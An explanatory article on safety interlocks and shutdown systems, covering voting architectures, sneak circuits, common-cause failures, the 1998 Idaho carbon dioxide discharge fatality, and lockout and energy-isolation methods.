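# Hidden Actuation Paths and Common-Cause Failures in Safety Interlocks and Shutdown Systems

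## Interlocks, shutdown systems and two ways they fail

A safety interlock is a device or piece of control logic that prevents a machine from acting unless set conditions are met. Interlocks keep a press from closing while its gate is open and a microwave oven from starting while its door is open. A shutdown system stops a running process when something has gone wrong. Factories, refineries, nuclear plants and spacecraft all depend on such systems. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, pose the same design problem because someone may need to stop them.

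Interlocks and shutdown systems can fail in two ways that are hard to foresee. Power or a command can reach a safety device by a route missing from the design drawings, so that the device acts when it should be off or stays idle when it should act. A single cause can also disable several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

Both kinds of failure threaten the safety function, which is an action that prevents or limits harm, such as stopping a machine, closing a valve or releasing an extinguishing gas. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls a device safety-related if it significantly reduces the risk of a hazard, or if the equipment needs it to reach or keep a safe state. For machinery, Baudoin and Bello (2014), in *Approaching standard EN ISO 13849-1 by designing a basic safety function*, give the emergency stop and the movable guard as basic examples of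 safety functions.

### A pump with a guard

For example, a pump driven by an electric motor may have a hinged guard over its rotating shaft, and opening the guard must stop the motor. A switch under the guard has two separate contacts, each feeding current to the coil of its own stop relay. A relay is an electrically operated switch. Its output contact stays closed while current flows through the coil, and a spring pulls it open when the current stops. The two relays' output contacts are in series in the motor's supply line, so the motor runs only while both are closed. Lifting the guard opens both switch contacts, which cuts the current to both coils. Both output contacts then open and the motor loses power.

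The interlock is the rule, enforced by this wiring, that the machine must not run with the guard open. A channel is one complete chain from sensor through logic to actuator that can carry out the safety function alone. Channel A runs from the first switch contact through relay A's coil to relay A's output contact, and channel B does the same with the other contact and relay B. In a refinery, the chain would be longer, perhaps from a pressure transmitter through a safety computer to a valve.

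The pump's interlock can fail in two opposite ways. A failure on demand occurs when the guard opens and the motor keeps running. A spurious actuation occurs when the motor stops even though the guard is shut and nobody is near it. Engineers also call this a spurious trip, a false trip or a nuisance trip, where "trip" means the protective action. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish three levels: one element operating falsely, the whole safety function operating falsely, and the process shutting down as a result. The distinction matters because a good design can let a single relay operate falsely without stopping anything.

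IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes a spurious actuation as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in its safe state. The label is only partly right, because spurious actuations can still cause harm. Lundteigen and Rausand list lost production, mechanical stress from stopping and restarting, the extra hazards of start-up, and operators' loss of trust in the system. Some spurious actuations are dangerous in themselves, such as an airbag inflating on the motorway or the outlet valve of an oil separator closing suddenly.

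### Voting

A relay contact can weld shut, and with only one relay a weld would leave the motor running with the guard open. With two contacts in series, either relay can stop the motor even if the other's contact has welded. Engineers call this arrangement 1oo2, or "one out of two", because one vote to trip is enough. Instrumentation Tools' *1oo2 Voting Architecture* explains that a false opening of either switch also stops the plant, so false stops happen twice as often as with one switch.

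If the two output contacts are wired in parallel instead, both relays must open before the motor loses power (2oo2). This reverses the trade-off, so one false dropout does no harm but one weld defeats the guard. Three relays voting 2oo3 ("two out of three") tolerate one fault of each kind, and *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* presents the arrangement as designed to do so.

Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule that a group needing k votes out of n to trip will still trip with n − k channels stuck, and will keep running with k − 1 channels voting falsely to trip. For a fixed n, raising k therefore lets the group tolerate more false votes but fewer stuck channels.

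An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the channels fail independently, each fails to respond to one demand in a hundred and drops out falsely once in ten years, and someone repairs a false dropout within a day. For 2oo3, the first false dropout occurs at a rate of 3λ, where λ is the rate for one channel. The function trips only if one of the other two channels drops out during the repair time T, which has a probability of about 2λT. The false trip rate is the product, 6λ²T, or about 0.00016 a year.

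| Arrangement | Stuck channels tolerated | False votes tolerated | Chance of not stopping on demand | Spurious stops per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel (1oo1) | 0 | 0 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1oo2 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | 0 | 1 | about 1 in 50 | 0.00005 |
| 2oo3 | 1 | 1 | about 3 in 10,000 | 0.00016 |
| 1oo3 | 2 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |

The 2oo3 row implies one spurious stop in 6,000 years, which is not credible. The calculation counts only channels that trip because of their own independent faults. Lundteigen and Rausand also count false demands, such as sunlight that sets off a flame detector or a real flame from a welder's torch. Three working flame detectors facing the same torch will all vote to trip. Leaving out false demands makes the table too optimistic, and assuming that channels fail independently does so even more.

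### What happens when the power goes

The pump stops when the current stops, a convention called de-energise to trip. According to Kenexis, a consultancy, signal energy usually holds the process in its normal condition. When that energy is lost, a spring or other energy store drives the final element (the valve or contactor that does the physical work) to its safe state. Energise to trip is the opposite, with a device that needs power to act.

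The choice is easy for the pump, as relay statistics show. *Energise to trip?*, by Foord and Howard, reproduces handbook figures in which 80 per cent of relay failures are contacts stuck open, 10 per cent are coil failures and 10 per cent are contacts that stay closed. In the pump's circuit, an open contact or a dead coil stops the motor. Roughly nine in ten relay failures therefore cause a nuisance trip that reveals the fault, and one in ten is dangerous. If the relay had to close to trip the pump, roughly nine in ten failures would be dangerous, and most of those would go unnoticed until the trip was needed.

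The drawback is again spurious actuation. A design that goes to its safe state on loss of power will do so at every power dip. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* treats this side effect as something designers should quantify. Spurious actuation can also happen when power returns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened *Issue 160* after events at three boiling-water reactors, where safety functions actuated by mistake when instruments lost and then regained power.

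Not every safety function can work this way. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* correctly starts with the hazard, which determines the action, which in turn determines the convention. Stopping a flow suits de-energise to trip. Flooding a room with extinguishing gas usually does not, because every power cut would release the gas on anyone inside. An energise-to-trip design prevents release during a power cut, but stray power can still trigger it. Even a system disabled by command can discharge, as a fire-suppression system in Idaho did in 1998. The cause was simpler at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in November 1980, where sprinklers went off because staff looking for an electrical fault in a fire-suppression system had left its automatic feature active (NRC, 1983).

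One plant can contain both conventions, fed by the same instruments. The reactor operators' study notes *Q11 — Containment Pressure Channel Loss* describe a case in which one channel measuring pressure in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, is already out of service and another loses power. The reactor trips and the emergency injection of cooling water starts, because those functions de-energise to actuate and the dead channel counts as a vote. The spray inside the containment stays off because it energises to actuate, so a dead channel does not count as a vote. According to companion notes, *Containment Spray*, operators avoid unwanted spraying by bypassing a failed spray channel, whereas they would set most other failed safety channels to "tripped".

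Whether a system is "fail-safe" therefore depends on the hazard. Cutting power to the pump protects a hand near the shaft, but it can start a different accident if the pump cools a furnace. The process industry's standard defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved, and Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state?* adds that for some processes this state exists only while the process keeps running.

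Foord and Howard found only a paragraph or two of published guidance on choosing between the conventions. They concluded that energise to trip can be made to work, but that there are more ways to get it wrong. They also concluded that some systems regarded as de-energise to trip contain elements that need power to act. Anyone relying on the label alone could miss those elements.

### Random failures, sneak circuits and common causes

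A relay welding shut after years of switching is a random component failure. One part stops meeting its specification at an unpredictable time, from a cause within the part itself. Better parts, regular testing and a second channel all help protect against such failures.

Rankin's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* defines a sneak circuit as a latent path, arising from a hidden relationship between stimulus and response, that causes an unwanted function or blocks a wanted one. The fault lies in the design, or in a difference between the design and what was built, rather than in a broken part. RADC's *Automated Sneak Circuit Analysis Technique* (1990) points out that the standard remedies therefore do little. Running parts well below their ratings does not help when the parts are fine, and a redundant copy of a flawed circuit has the same flaw. Software can have the same problem. Naval Sea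 Systems Command, the US Navy's engineering arm, describes a sneak condition as one inadvertently designed into either hardware or software.

A common-cause failure takes out two or more channels through one shared cause, at once or within a short time. In this case components may well have failed, but they did not fail independently. The chance that channels A and B are both down is the chance that A is down multiplied by the chance that B is down given that A is. The 1oo2 row in the table uses 1 in 100 for the second number. If B is down in one out of every ten cases in which A is, the guard fails on one demand in 1,000, ten times the rate in the table. The beta factor is the usual one-number estimate of how much of a channel's failure rate comes from shared causes. Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that after almost five decades of analysis there is still no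 generally accepted definition. The IEC 61508 definition requires the whole system to fail, while nuclear practice requires only that two components be down from a shared cause.

One stray wire on the pump can produce both of the less familiar kinds. Suppose the line feeding relay A also runs through a stop button on the operator's desk, and an electrician replacing a terminal block has left a short wire, not shown on any drawing, between the live ends of the two relay coils. Lifting the guard opens both switch contacts, so both coils lose current and the pump stops. The system therefore passes the obvious test.

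Suppose an operator shuts the guard, starts the pump and then presses the stop button. The button opens line A, which should make relay A drop out and stop the motor. But line B is still live, and current flows through the stray wire into relay A's coil, so both relays stay energized and the pump keeps running. Every part, including the stray wire, has worked normally. This is a sneak circuit, and here it causes a failure on demand.

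Next suppose that a chafed cable puts a permanent live voltage on relay A's coil. Without the stray wire, this fault would affect only one channel. When someone lifted the guard, relay A would stay energized, but relay B would drop out and stop the motor. The stray wire carries the voltage to both coils, so the one damaged cable disables both channels and the pump runs with its guard open. Rausand and Lundteigen would call the damaged cable the root cause and the wire the coupling factor, because it exposes both relays to the fault.

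A shared cause is not always hidden. The two contacts in the guard switch move on a single lever, so a strip of tape over that lever defeats both channels, as anyone who has read the drawing can see. A shared cause also doesn't always begin with a failure. NRC's *Issue 57* concerns fire-suppression systems that discharge onto other safety equipment, so that the spurious actuation of one safety function is the common cause that disables another. The analysts assumed that the recorded events amounted to potential losses of a plant's whole emergency power supply or of its high-pressure cooling injection, and on that basis estimated about one such loss per system in 300 reactor-years.

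### Where the two subjects came from

Sneak analysis grew out of spaceflight. In the case NASA gave its contractors as the original example, a rocket engine shut down just after lift-off. RADC identifies the rocket as a Redstone. Two cables connected it to the ground, and the one carrying the electrical return pulled out a fraction of a second before the one carrying power. With its normal return path gone, the current ran backwards through the engine-cutoff relay and out through a safety ground, which Rankin explains designers had added to prevent accidental aborts. In early 1968, NASA set a Boeing team to search the Apollo spacecraft for similar unintended current paths. Within about two years the team had found more than 60, most of which a change in crew procedure could prevent. Rankin and Williams then argued in *Sneak circuit analysis of instrumentation and control systems* that the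 technique also suited industrial control systems.

Common-cause analysis came from nuclear power. The chapter *Common-Cause Failures* dates its use in reactor risk studies to the early 1970s. In 1975, a US government study of reactor safety gave the first guideline for modelling such failures, and K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor. Aviation also took up the subject, and Norway's offshore oil industry followed in the mid-1980s.

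According to Rausand and Lundteigen, practically every functional-safety standard now requires engineers to consider common causes. Sneak analysis, however, remained expensive specialist work, and NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) recommended it only where the potential for a hazard was high.

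## A disabled fire-suppression system that discharged: Idaho, 1998

Building 648 was in the Test Reactor Area of the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, a US government research site. It housed switchgear, the heavy circuit breakers that distribute power to other buildings. A carbon dioxide fire-suppression system protected this equipment. Carbon dioxide kills people at concentrations well below those needed to put out a fire.

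The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report of the July 28, 1998 Fatality* (1998) describes 55 cylinders, each containing 100 pounds of gas, in a shed against the building. Two of them had control heads, which are valves that open when they receive current, in this case from a fire panel in the building. Once those two cylinders opened, their pressure opened the other 53, and nobody could abort the discharge. This was an energise-to-trip design, so a power cut should have left the gas in its cylinders.

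The system had two delays to give people time to leave. A fire signal started an alarm and a 30-second countdown in the panel's software. After the countdown, the panel powered the control heads, and a restriction in the pipework held the gas back for another 25 seconds. If the heads opened by accident, there would be no alarm or countdown, and gas would enter the building after 25 seconds.

### The evening of 28 July

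Thirteen workers were in the building to prepare for maintenance on the breakers. Earlier crews had cut power to one section of the switchgear at a time. For electrical safety, this crew planned to shut down every section at once, which would also cut mains power to the fire panel, a Notifier AFP-200 installed the year before.

At the briefing, an operator asked whether someone should take the control heads off the cylinders, and was told that disabling the system at the panel would prevent any discharge. At 5:44 p.m. the two release circuits were switched off in the panel's software. This step, which the site called "impairment", was an inhibit, a command that disables a function but leaves its power and output connected.

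Soon after 6 p.m. operators began opening eight 4160-volt breakers, about ten seconds apart. Within seconds of the last one opening, carbon dioxide poured from the ceiling nozzles, though no alarm had sounded. Witnesses heard a hiss and then a "woosh", then could see nothing. The board estimated that the air was about half carbon dioxide and roughly 10.5 per cent oxygen.

Eight people groped their way out and five collapsed inside. Rescuers without breathing apparatus brought out three of the five, and properly equipped teams reached the other two at 6:33 p.m. One of those two, an electrician, died. Three of the survivors were hospitalized.

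The U.S. Department of Energy's board concluded that the control heads opened when breaker 13 cut the panel's mains supply, and that a delay device then held back the gas for 25 seconds. Everyone present thought the last breaker, which came later in the sequence, had triggered the discharge. The board had not yet tested the delay device to confirm the 25-second figure. If it was right, thirteen people went on working for that long with gas already in the pipework.

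### From a power cut to a release command

The board could not explain how opening a breaker had produced a release signal. Lockheed Martin Idaho Technologies, the company that ran the site, investigated with two independent laboratories. *Identification of the Specific Mechanism* (Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, 1999) attributes the signal to how the panel's power supplies behaved in the first moments after the mains failed, and reports that no part of the panel had broken.

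Inside the panel, a regulated 24-volt line fed a converter, which supplied 5 volts to the microprocessor and most of the logic. A separate, unregulated 24-volt line powered the output circuits, including the two that operated the control heads. When the mains failed, a relay took between one and three seconds to connect the standby battery. Until then, the panel had only the charge left in its circuits.

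A latch, a chip that stays on once triggered until it is reset, sat between the microprocessor and each output. It switched on only when its reset pin and a data pin were both at high voltage at the instant a pulse rose on its clock pin. In normal operation, a clock pulse arrived every 250 milliseconds and the data pulses arrived at other times. A genuine fire signal made the clock and data pulses coincide.

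In February 1999 the engineers recorded the failure on Building 648's own panel. They heated the surroundings to about 100°F (38°C) to match the evening of the accident, and then opened one switch that fed only the panel and its battery charger. The events ran in this order:

1. The mains voltage fell to zero. The battery relay had not yet moved.
2. Within 0.15 seconds the regulated 24-volt line was falling. Once it dropped below about 7 volts, the 5-volt supply began to fall too.
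3. At about 3 volts the microprocessor, whose specified range is 5 volts plus or minus 10 per cent, began to emit random pulses.
4. About 0.36 seconds after the mains failed, a stray data pulse coincided with a stray clock pulse, and the latch switched on.
5. The latch turned on a transistor, which closed the release relay. The relay connected the control head to the unregulated 24-volt line for about an eighth of a second, long enough to open it.

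The panel was dangerous because, as power faded, its microprocessor failed before the latch chip and the output line did. The latch chip is specified for 2 to 6 volts, so at 3 volts it still responded normally to a microprocessor that no longer worked properly. In an earlier recording on the same panel, the output line was still above 20 volts when the heads opened. If that line had lost power first, the stray command could not have opened them.

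The sequence also explains why the inhibit did not prevent the discharge. The inhibit was a setting in the panel's program, but the stray pulses came from outside the program and reached the latch directly, downstream of any software check. After the accident, Notifier told the board that the disable function worked "via software logic" and did not physically open the circuit.

The alarm and the event log depended on the same program. The panel's history for that evening showed no alarm, commanded output or malfunction, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the panel had done nothing. According to Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Supplemental Response to the Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1999), this one chip discharged the gas, gave no warning in the building, and did not notify the site's fire service or signal the neighbouring buildings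 to evacuate. The response calls this a common-cause risk of putting many functions in one microprocessor. The inhibit, the alarm and the log looked like three separate safeguards on paper, but a single dip in voltage disabled all of them.

### Why a bigger battery exposed the defect

The same panel behaved safely when it used its own internal battery charger. In that arrangement, a voltage regulator fed charging current to the battery. When the mains failed, current flowed backwards from the battery through the regulator and kept the 24-volt line powered, so the 5-volt supply stayed at 5 volts until the battery relay moved.

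This backward flow, which had kept the panel safe, was itself a hidden path that nobody seems to have designed. Engineers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory found no conventional route for it on the circuit drawing, and the regulator's manufacturers had no specifications for running the part in reverse. The engineers called it only the "apparent" mechanism, but their recordings support it, since the 5-volt line stayed level when the path was intact and collapsed when it was cut.

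Building 648 lost that protection because local standards required 60 hours of battery backup, which was meant to make the panel more dependable. Engineers calculated a need for 25.3 ampere-hours and chose 55 ampere-hour batteries for margin. Notifier's manual required an external charger for batteries of 20 ampere-hours or more, and installers fitting one had to cut a wire link, or jumper, on the circuit board. The instruction was also printed on the board beside the link. A factory-trained installer followed it, and cutting the link broke the backward path. This left the panel vulnerable in the first second of every power cut.

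The internal charger only hid the defect. A panel that had one was just as vulnerable if its battery was dead or disconnected, because no current could flow back.

According to Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's supplemental response, Notifier warned in a June 1997 charger manual against using that external charger with the AFP-200, and dropped the charger from a revised panel manual that August. The panel in Building 648 had gone into service in the spring of 1997 under the old instructions, and the contractor maintains that nobody told the site of the change. Notifier answered the board's questions in August 1998, writing that its testing had shown that a power loss could momentarily activate the outputs of a panel with the external charger.

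### The test counts

The engineers cut mains power more than 1,000 times to panels in the two vulnerable arrangements, either with the external charger fitted or with the battery disconnected. One or more output circuits fired in more than 30 of these tests, or about 3 per cent. No circuit fired when they cut power more than 600 times to panels with the internal charger and a well-charged battery. The Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory reports the same random firing at both independent laboratories, at the contractor's laboratory and in Building 648, so the defect was not limited to one panel.

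Disabling the release circuits in software had no discernible effect on any of this. In the February test, two circuits fired, one of them while disabled.

The 3 per cent is an average over mixed conditions. The chance of a discharge on 28 July may have been higher, because warmer panels fired more often and that evening was warm. Still, a fault that appears in only about three transfers in a hundred is easy to miss, which helps to explain why nobody had seen it. In the 16 months before the accident, the panel had gone from mains to battery ten times without incident. Six of those transfers were for acceptance tests or for replacing chips in the panel.

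Certification had not caught it either. Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, two American bodies that test safety equipment, had both listed or approved the panel. Argonne National Laboratory had proposed an explicit rule against releasing gas on loss of power to the committee responsible for the US fire alarm code, but the committee turned it down because it thought the existing provisions and laboratory tests were adequate.

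### How the board's account changed

On 14 August 1998, investigators repeated the breaker sequence with the gas disconnected. On the first attempt, opening breaker 13 briefly shut down the panel and fired both control heads, without an alarm or a log entry. The investigators called off two further breaker tests to protect the electronics. One of the heads then fired again while they were removing power from the panel to copy its data.

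The U.S. Department of Energy's board inferred from this that a voltage surge had probably entered the panel from outside. It suspected two departures from the installation instructions: an unfiltered auxiliary power supply on one release circuit and faulty shielding on the signal wiring. It labelled this a hypothesis and told the contractor to find the actual mechanism. Elsewhere in the same report, the board came closer to that mechanism by suggesting that the panel had briefly lost power and fired the heads as it came back on its battery.

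The 1999 tests confirmed the trigger but corrected most of the rest of the earlier explanation. The problem was a missing voltage, and the false signals arose inside the panel. The heads fired in less than half a second, before the battery was connected, rather than as the panel recovered. The suspected installation errors were irrelevant, because panels fired with and without the auxiliary supply, and shielding on external wiring could not stop pulses that began on the circuit board.

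The contractor also offered a direct test of the surge theory, in which one laboratory ran a panel through more than 12,000 power cycles next to motors, transformers and other sources of electrical noise, and recorded no false release from noise. This evidence is weaker than it looks. At a failure rate of 3 per cent, a vulnerable panel would have fired hundreds of times from the power cuts alone, so either that panel was in the protected arrangement or the cycles did not interrupt its supply. The February recordings are more convincing, because they show that opening one small switch was enough.

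### The barriers that were missing

The board's most important finding was that no signal from the panel, whatever its cause, could have released the gas if someone had lifted the control heads off the cylinders. A 1982 site procedure required this step, and crews had locked out the system for electrical maintenance in the same building in February and May of 1998. In July the planners relied on the panel setting instead. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, some people at the briefing believed that with this setting the system could not activate under any circumstances.

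Lifting the heads would not have stopped every possible discharge, and the board preferred a lockable valve in the gas line, which Building 648 did not have. The board faulted the planners for treating electronic impairment, a maintenance measure, as protection for people. Notifier agreed in its reply that a software disable was not sufficient protection with people in the area.

The second missing barrier was a warning triggered by the gas itself. Design documents from 1971 included pressure switches on the pipework between the cylinders and the 25-second delay. The designers later deleted them, and the 1997 upgrade did not put them back. These switches respond to pressure regardless of what opened the cylinders, and the board thought they would have given people at least 25 seconds to get out.

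That estimate holds only if the fire panel's microprocessor would have recovered once the battery connected, because the switch the board described would have sent its warning through the panel. The microprocessor probably had time to recover, since the relay needed three seconds at most. According to the contractor, the 1971 plan called for wiring the switches directly to an alarm gong, which would have bypassed the microprocessor.

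The contractor disputed both findings. Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's supplemental response argues that the rules did not require a lockout, because the crew was not working on the gas system and knew the hazard. It also argues that the fire code did not require the pressure switch. The board had found that the workers had no training on the carbon dioxide hazard and described the alarm variously as a buzzer, a bell or a siren, so the claim that they knew the hazard is hard to accept. The contractor also had an obvious interest in showing compliance. But it could be right about what the rules required in 1998 without weakening the board's practical point that the same stray pulses would have released no gas if the control heads had been off the cylinders.

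## Taking a safety function out of service and putting it back

Maintenance crews often have to switch off a safety function, for example to test a valve without stopping the plant, or to work in a room that an extinguishing system could fill with gas. The Idaho crew used a setting in the fire panel, and could instead have lifted the control heads off the gas cylinders. These methods, and several between them, differ mainly in how many parts must keep working properly for the function to stay off.

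### From a setting to removal

The table lists the methods for a gas extinguishing system, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Routes it closes | Routes it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit by software | Commands that pass through the program's check | Stray signals beyond the check, manual release | Seconds to apply, easy to forget |
| Disconnect the output | Anything the controller sends down that wire | Voltage reaching the wire beyond the gap, manual release | A technician's time, possible wiring errors on return |
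| Cut the supply | Whatever runs only on that supply | Batteries, capacitors, other feeds, false signals as the voltage falls | Alarms and logs may go dead too |
| Isolate every energy source physically | All the sources the crew has found | Sources nobody found, energy already past the isolator | Valves or switches that take a lock, and time |
| Discharge stored energy | Capacitors, springs, trapped pressure | Energy that builds up again | Waiting, measuring and later recharging |
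| Remove the actuator | Every route that acts through it | Other actuators, energy inside the removed part | The slowest return, possible refitting errors |

A software inhibit suits a short test in which a false actuation would only reduce production. It is a poor choice where a false actuation could kill someone, because a fault anywhere between the program and the actuator can still cause one. Unplugging the actuator's wire prevents any fault inside the controller, including an unforeseen one, from triggering the actuator. But unplugging the wire does not block a voltage that enters on the actuator's side of the disconnection, as happened with the chafed cable in the pump example.

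Cutting the power supply can be more dangerous than leaving it on. In Idaho, the loss of mains power set off the discharge. It is safer to disconnect the actuator before cutting the controller's power.

A closed valve or an open switch blocks energy whatever the controller does, but a crew can lock only the sources it knows about. One machine may have several, such as an electrical feed, a compressed-air line and a raised load. Removing the actuator requires less knowledge of these sources, so it is an attractive option when the drawings may be wrong.

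### Why a stop button does not isolate

*The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's federal rule 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It requires workers to use an energy-isolating device, defined as a mechanical device that physically prevents the transmission or release of energy. Manual circuit breakers, disconnect switches, line valves and blocks qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not.

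For example, the pump's stop button interrupts only the current through a relay coil, so a welded contact or a stray wire can keep the motor powered. A disconnect switch in the motor's supply line interrupts the motor's own current, so it works despite either fault.

OSHA's *Interpretation of "Energy Isolation Device" Application of 1910.147 to Conveyors* (1991) states that assured control of a motor starter in its "off" condition does not count as isolation. Manufacturers have since built control circuits with redundant, self-checking channels, and in 2019 OSHA asked industry for information on whether to accept some of them. One practical argument for accepting them is that a worker who clears a jam twenty times a shift will be tempted to skip a slow lockout. OSHA already exempts minor, routine adjustments during production from lockout if other measures give effective protection.

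OSHA also fixes the order of work:

1. Find out what energy the machine holds and how to control it.
2. Shut the machine down in the normal way.
3. Operate every isolating device.
4. Fix a lock, or in some cases a warning tag, to each device.
5. Release, disconnect or restrain any stored energy.
6. Verify the isolation before starting work.

A lock holds the device in its safe position, while a tag is only a warning not to operate it. OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags can create a false sense of security.

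### Stopping with the power still connected

Machines also need faster ways to stop than a lockout. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines (2016, amended in 2021), defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the actuators, and the machine coasts to rest unless a brake stops it. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest and then removes it. A category 2 stop also uses power to bring the machine to rest, but leaves the power on.

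An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 0 depends on fewer parts, but a heavy spindle may coast for much longer than its motor would take to brake it. The choice depends on whether a longer coast or a braking failure is the greater danger. No stop category amounts to a lockout, because the supply may remain live up to the device that stopped the machine.

Many modern motor drives also offer "safe torque off", a function defined in IEC 61800-5-2. A typical drive turns a motor by switching six transistors in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate channels. A shorted transistor then can't keep the motor turning, because a steady current produces no rotating field. If two transistors short at once, a permanent-magnet motor can jerk by up to half a turn divided by its number of pole pairs before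 stopping.

Safe torque off is far stronger than a software inhibit, because stray power would have to arrive in the right pattern to drive the motor. But the drive's capacitors stay charged, the motor terminals may carry a dangerous voltage, and a raised load can fall unless a brake holds it. Safe torque off doesn't physically disconnect anything, so it would not meet OSHA's definition of an isolating device.

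### Energy that stays behind

OSHA classes equipment as energized if it is connected to an energy source or still holds stored energy. A car's airbag control unit, for example, stores energy in a capacitor because a severe crash can destroy the battery or cut its cables before the airbags fire. That energy can also fire an airbag at a mechanic who has already disconnected the battery, so repair manuals specify a wait after disconnecting it, often one to several minutes.

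An example with invented numbers shows what the wait achieves. A capacitor of 5,000 microfarads charged to 25 volts holds about 1.6 joules. Suppose it drains through a 5,000-ohm resistor. The remaining energy after t seconds is:

E(t) = ½CV² × e^(−2t/RC)

Here C is the capacitance, V is the starting voltage, R is the resistance, and RC is 25 seconds. If the igniter needs 5 millijoules to fire, a mechanic who waits 60 seconds is still in danger, because about 13 millijoules remain. The energy falls below 5 millijoules after about 72 seconds, and only about 1 millijoule is left by 90 seconds.

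The calculation assumes that the resistor is intact. If it has broken, the capacitor could hold a dangerous charge for much longer, and workers could not tell this from the elapsed time. OSHA therefore makes verification a separate step and requires workers to keep verifying where energy could build up again, as it would behind a leaking valve.

After the wait, the technician unplugs the airbag's igniter. Many connectors then short the igniter's two terminals together, so a stray voltage cannot easily drive current through the igniter. The removed airbag still contains its propellant, so technicians carry it with the cushion facing away from them.

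### Valves that lock out gas

For an extinguishing gas, the isolator is a lockable valve in the discharge pipe. The Idaho building had no such valve, and Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory's *Review of the Code Compliance, Design, and Installation* (1999) argues that the rules did not require one. OSHA requires isolating devices on new or heavily modified equipment to accept a lock, but the contractor's reviewers reasoned that this requirement did not apply because the system had no isolating device. The 1993 edition of NFPA 12, the US standard for carbon dioxide systems, required a lockout only when people unfamiliar with the system were present.

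The wording supports much of that reading, but the result is perverse because a system with no isolator escapes a rule that a system with a poor one would break. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes the standard, later closed much of the gap. ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019) reproduces clauses from the 2008 edition that require a lockout on every system protecting a space a person could enter. Owners had until the end of 2008 to upgrade existing systems. The clauses also forbid using a service disconnect switch in place of a lockout valve.

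Even with a valve installed, the 2008 clauses would not have required the Idaho crew to close it. The clauses require crews to lock out the gas system, or evacuate, during maintenance or testing of that system. They also require a lockout whenever people are present if the system has no time delay. The Idaho crew was working on switchgear, and the gas system there had a time delay.

*Precautions in connection with repairs and inspections of carbon dioxide systems*, from Norway's labour inspectorate (Arbeidstilsynet), applies to repair and inspection work in any room protected by a carbon dioxide system. Workers must secure the release mechanism and lock the main valves shut. If the valves can't be locked, workers must fit a spectacle flange (a figure-eight plate with one open ring and one solid disc) with the solid disc blocking the pipe.

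Ships in the United States follow nearly the opposite rule. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Shipboard Fire Suppression Final Rule Published* describes lockout valves as a way to protect people from accidental discharge during maintenance and testing of the gas system. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Lockout valves* requires the master to keep the valve locked open at all other times. This is probably because a crew at sea cannot call a fire brigade.

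A closed lockout valve can still leave a smaller route open for the gas. Some systems use the carbon dioxide itself to sound a warning horn. A forum post by an engineer, nucleareng78, in *nfpa 12 interpretation for co2 supression*, describes equipment with a lockout valve on the main discharge line but none on the branch to the horn. The post is unverified, but the mechanism is simple. ORR Protection gives a flow of about 3 pounds a minute for one such horn, or roughly 26 cubic feet of gas a minute. In an unventilated enclosure of 1,000 cubic feet, that flow would raise the carbon dioxide concentration to 4 per cent in about a minute and a half. Under the 2008 clauses, nobody may stay in a concentration above that level without breathing apparatus and training in its use.

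Guidance still differs on what counts as a lockout. The insurer AXA XL accepts approved key-operated switches as well as valves for entry into confined spaces, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on substituting a disconnect switch. Designers should use the latest edition of NFPA's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2025) rather than the 2008 clauses.

### Making stray power harmless

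Locks and valves protect people only if someone sets them before the danger arises. Designers of nuclear weapons could not rely on this, because a weapon must stay inert in an aircraft crash or a fuel fire, when nobody is there to lock anything, and still work when ordered. From the early 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States based the weapons' electrical safety on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

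Isolation means enclosing the parts needed for detonation in a barrier that keeps electrical energy out. Energy can enter only through a switch called a strong link, whose contacts must stay open through a severe accident.

Incompatibility means that the strong link responds only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Neither a battery voltage nor a lightning strike will close it. A typical design needs a fixed sequence of 24 pulses of two kinds, and locks after a wrong pulse. If each stray pulse were equally likely to be either kind, a random sequence would match about once in 17 million (2²⁴) tries. But a vibrating contact can produce a regular train of pulses, so engineers choose irregular sequences.

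Inoperability covers accidents severe enough to break the barrier. Engineers place a weak link, such as a capacitor the firing circuit needs, where it will heat up along with the strong link. The weak link fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong link, so in a fire the weapon should become unable to detonate before the barrier fails.

The order in which parts fail is the most useful idea here for other safety systems. In the Idaho panel, the processor failed before the output supply collapsed. If the output supply had collapsed first, it would have worked as a weak link.

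Incompatibility can also help a shutdown system, where the danger is stray power that keeps a machine running. If the driver for the pump's relay energises the coil only while it receives a continuous train of pulses, a steady stray voltage at the driver's input would stop the pump. A voltage applied directly to the coil would still hold the relay closed, so the driver has to be as close to the relay as possible. Inoperability transfers less easily, because it requires permanent failure in a fire, which suits a weapon but would make a sprinkler useless.

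### When the missing function is needed

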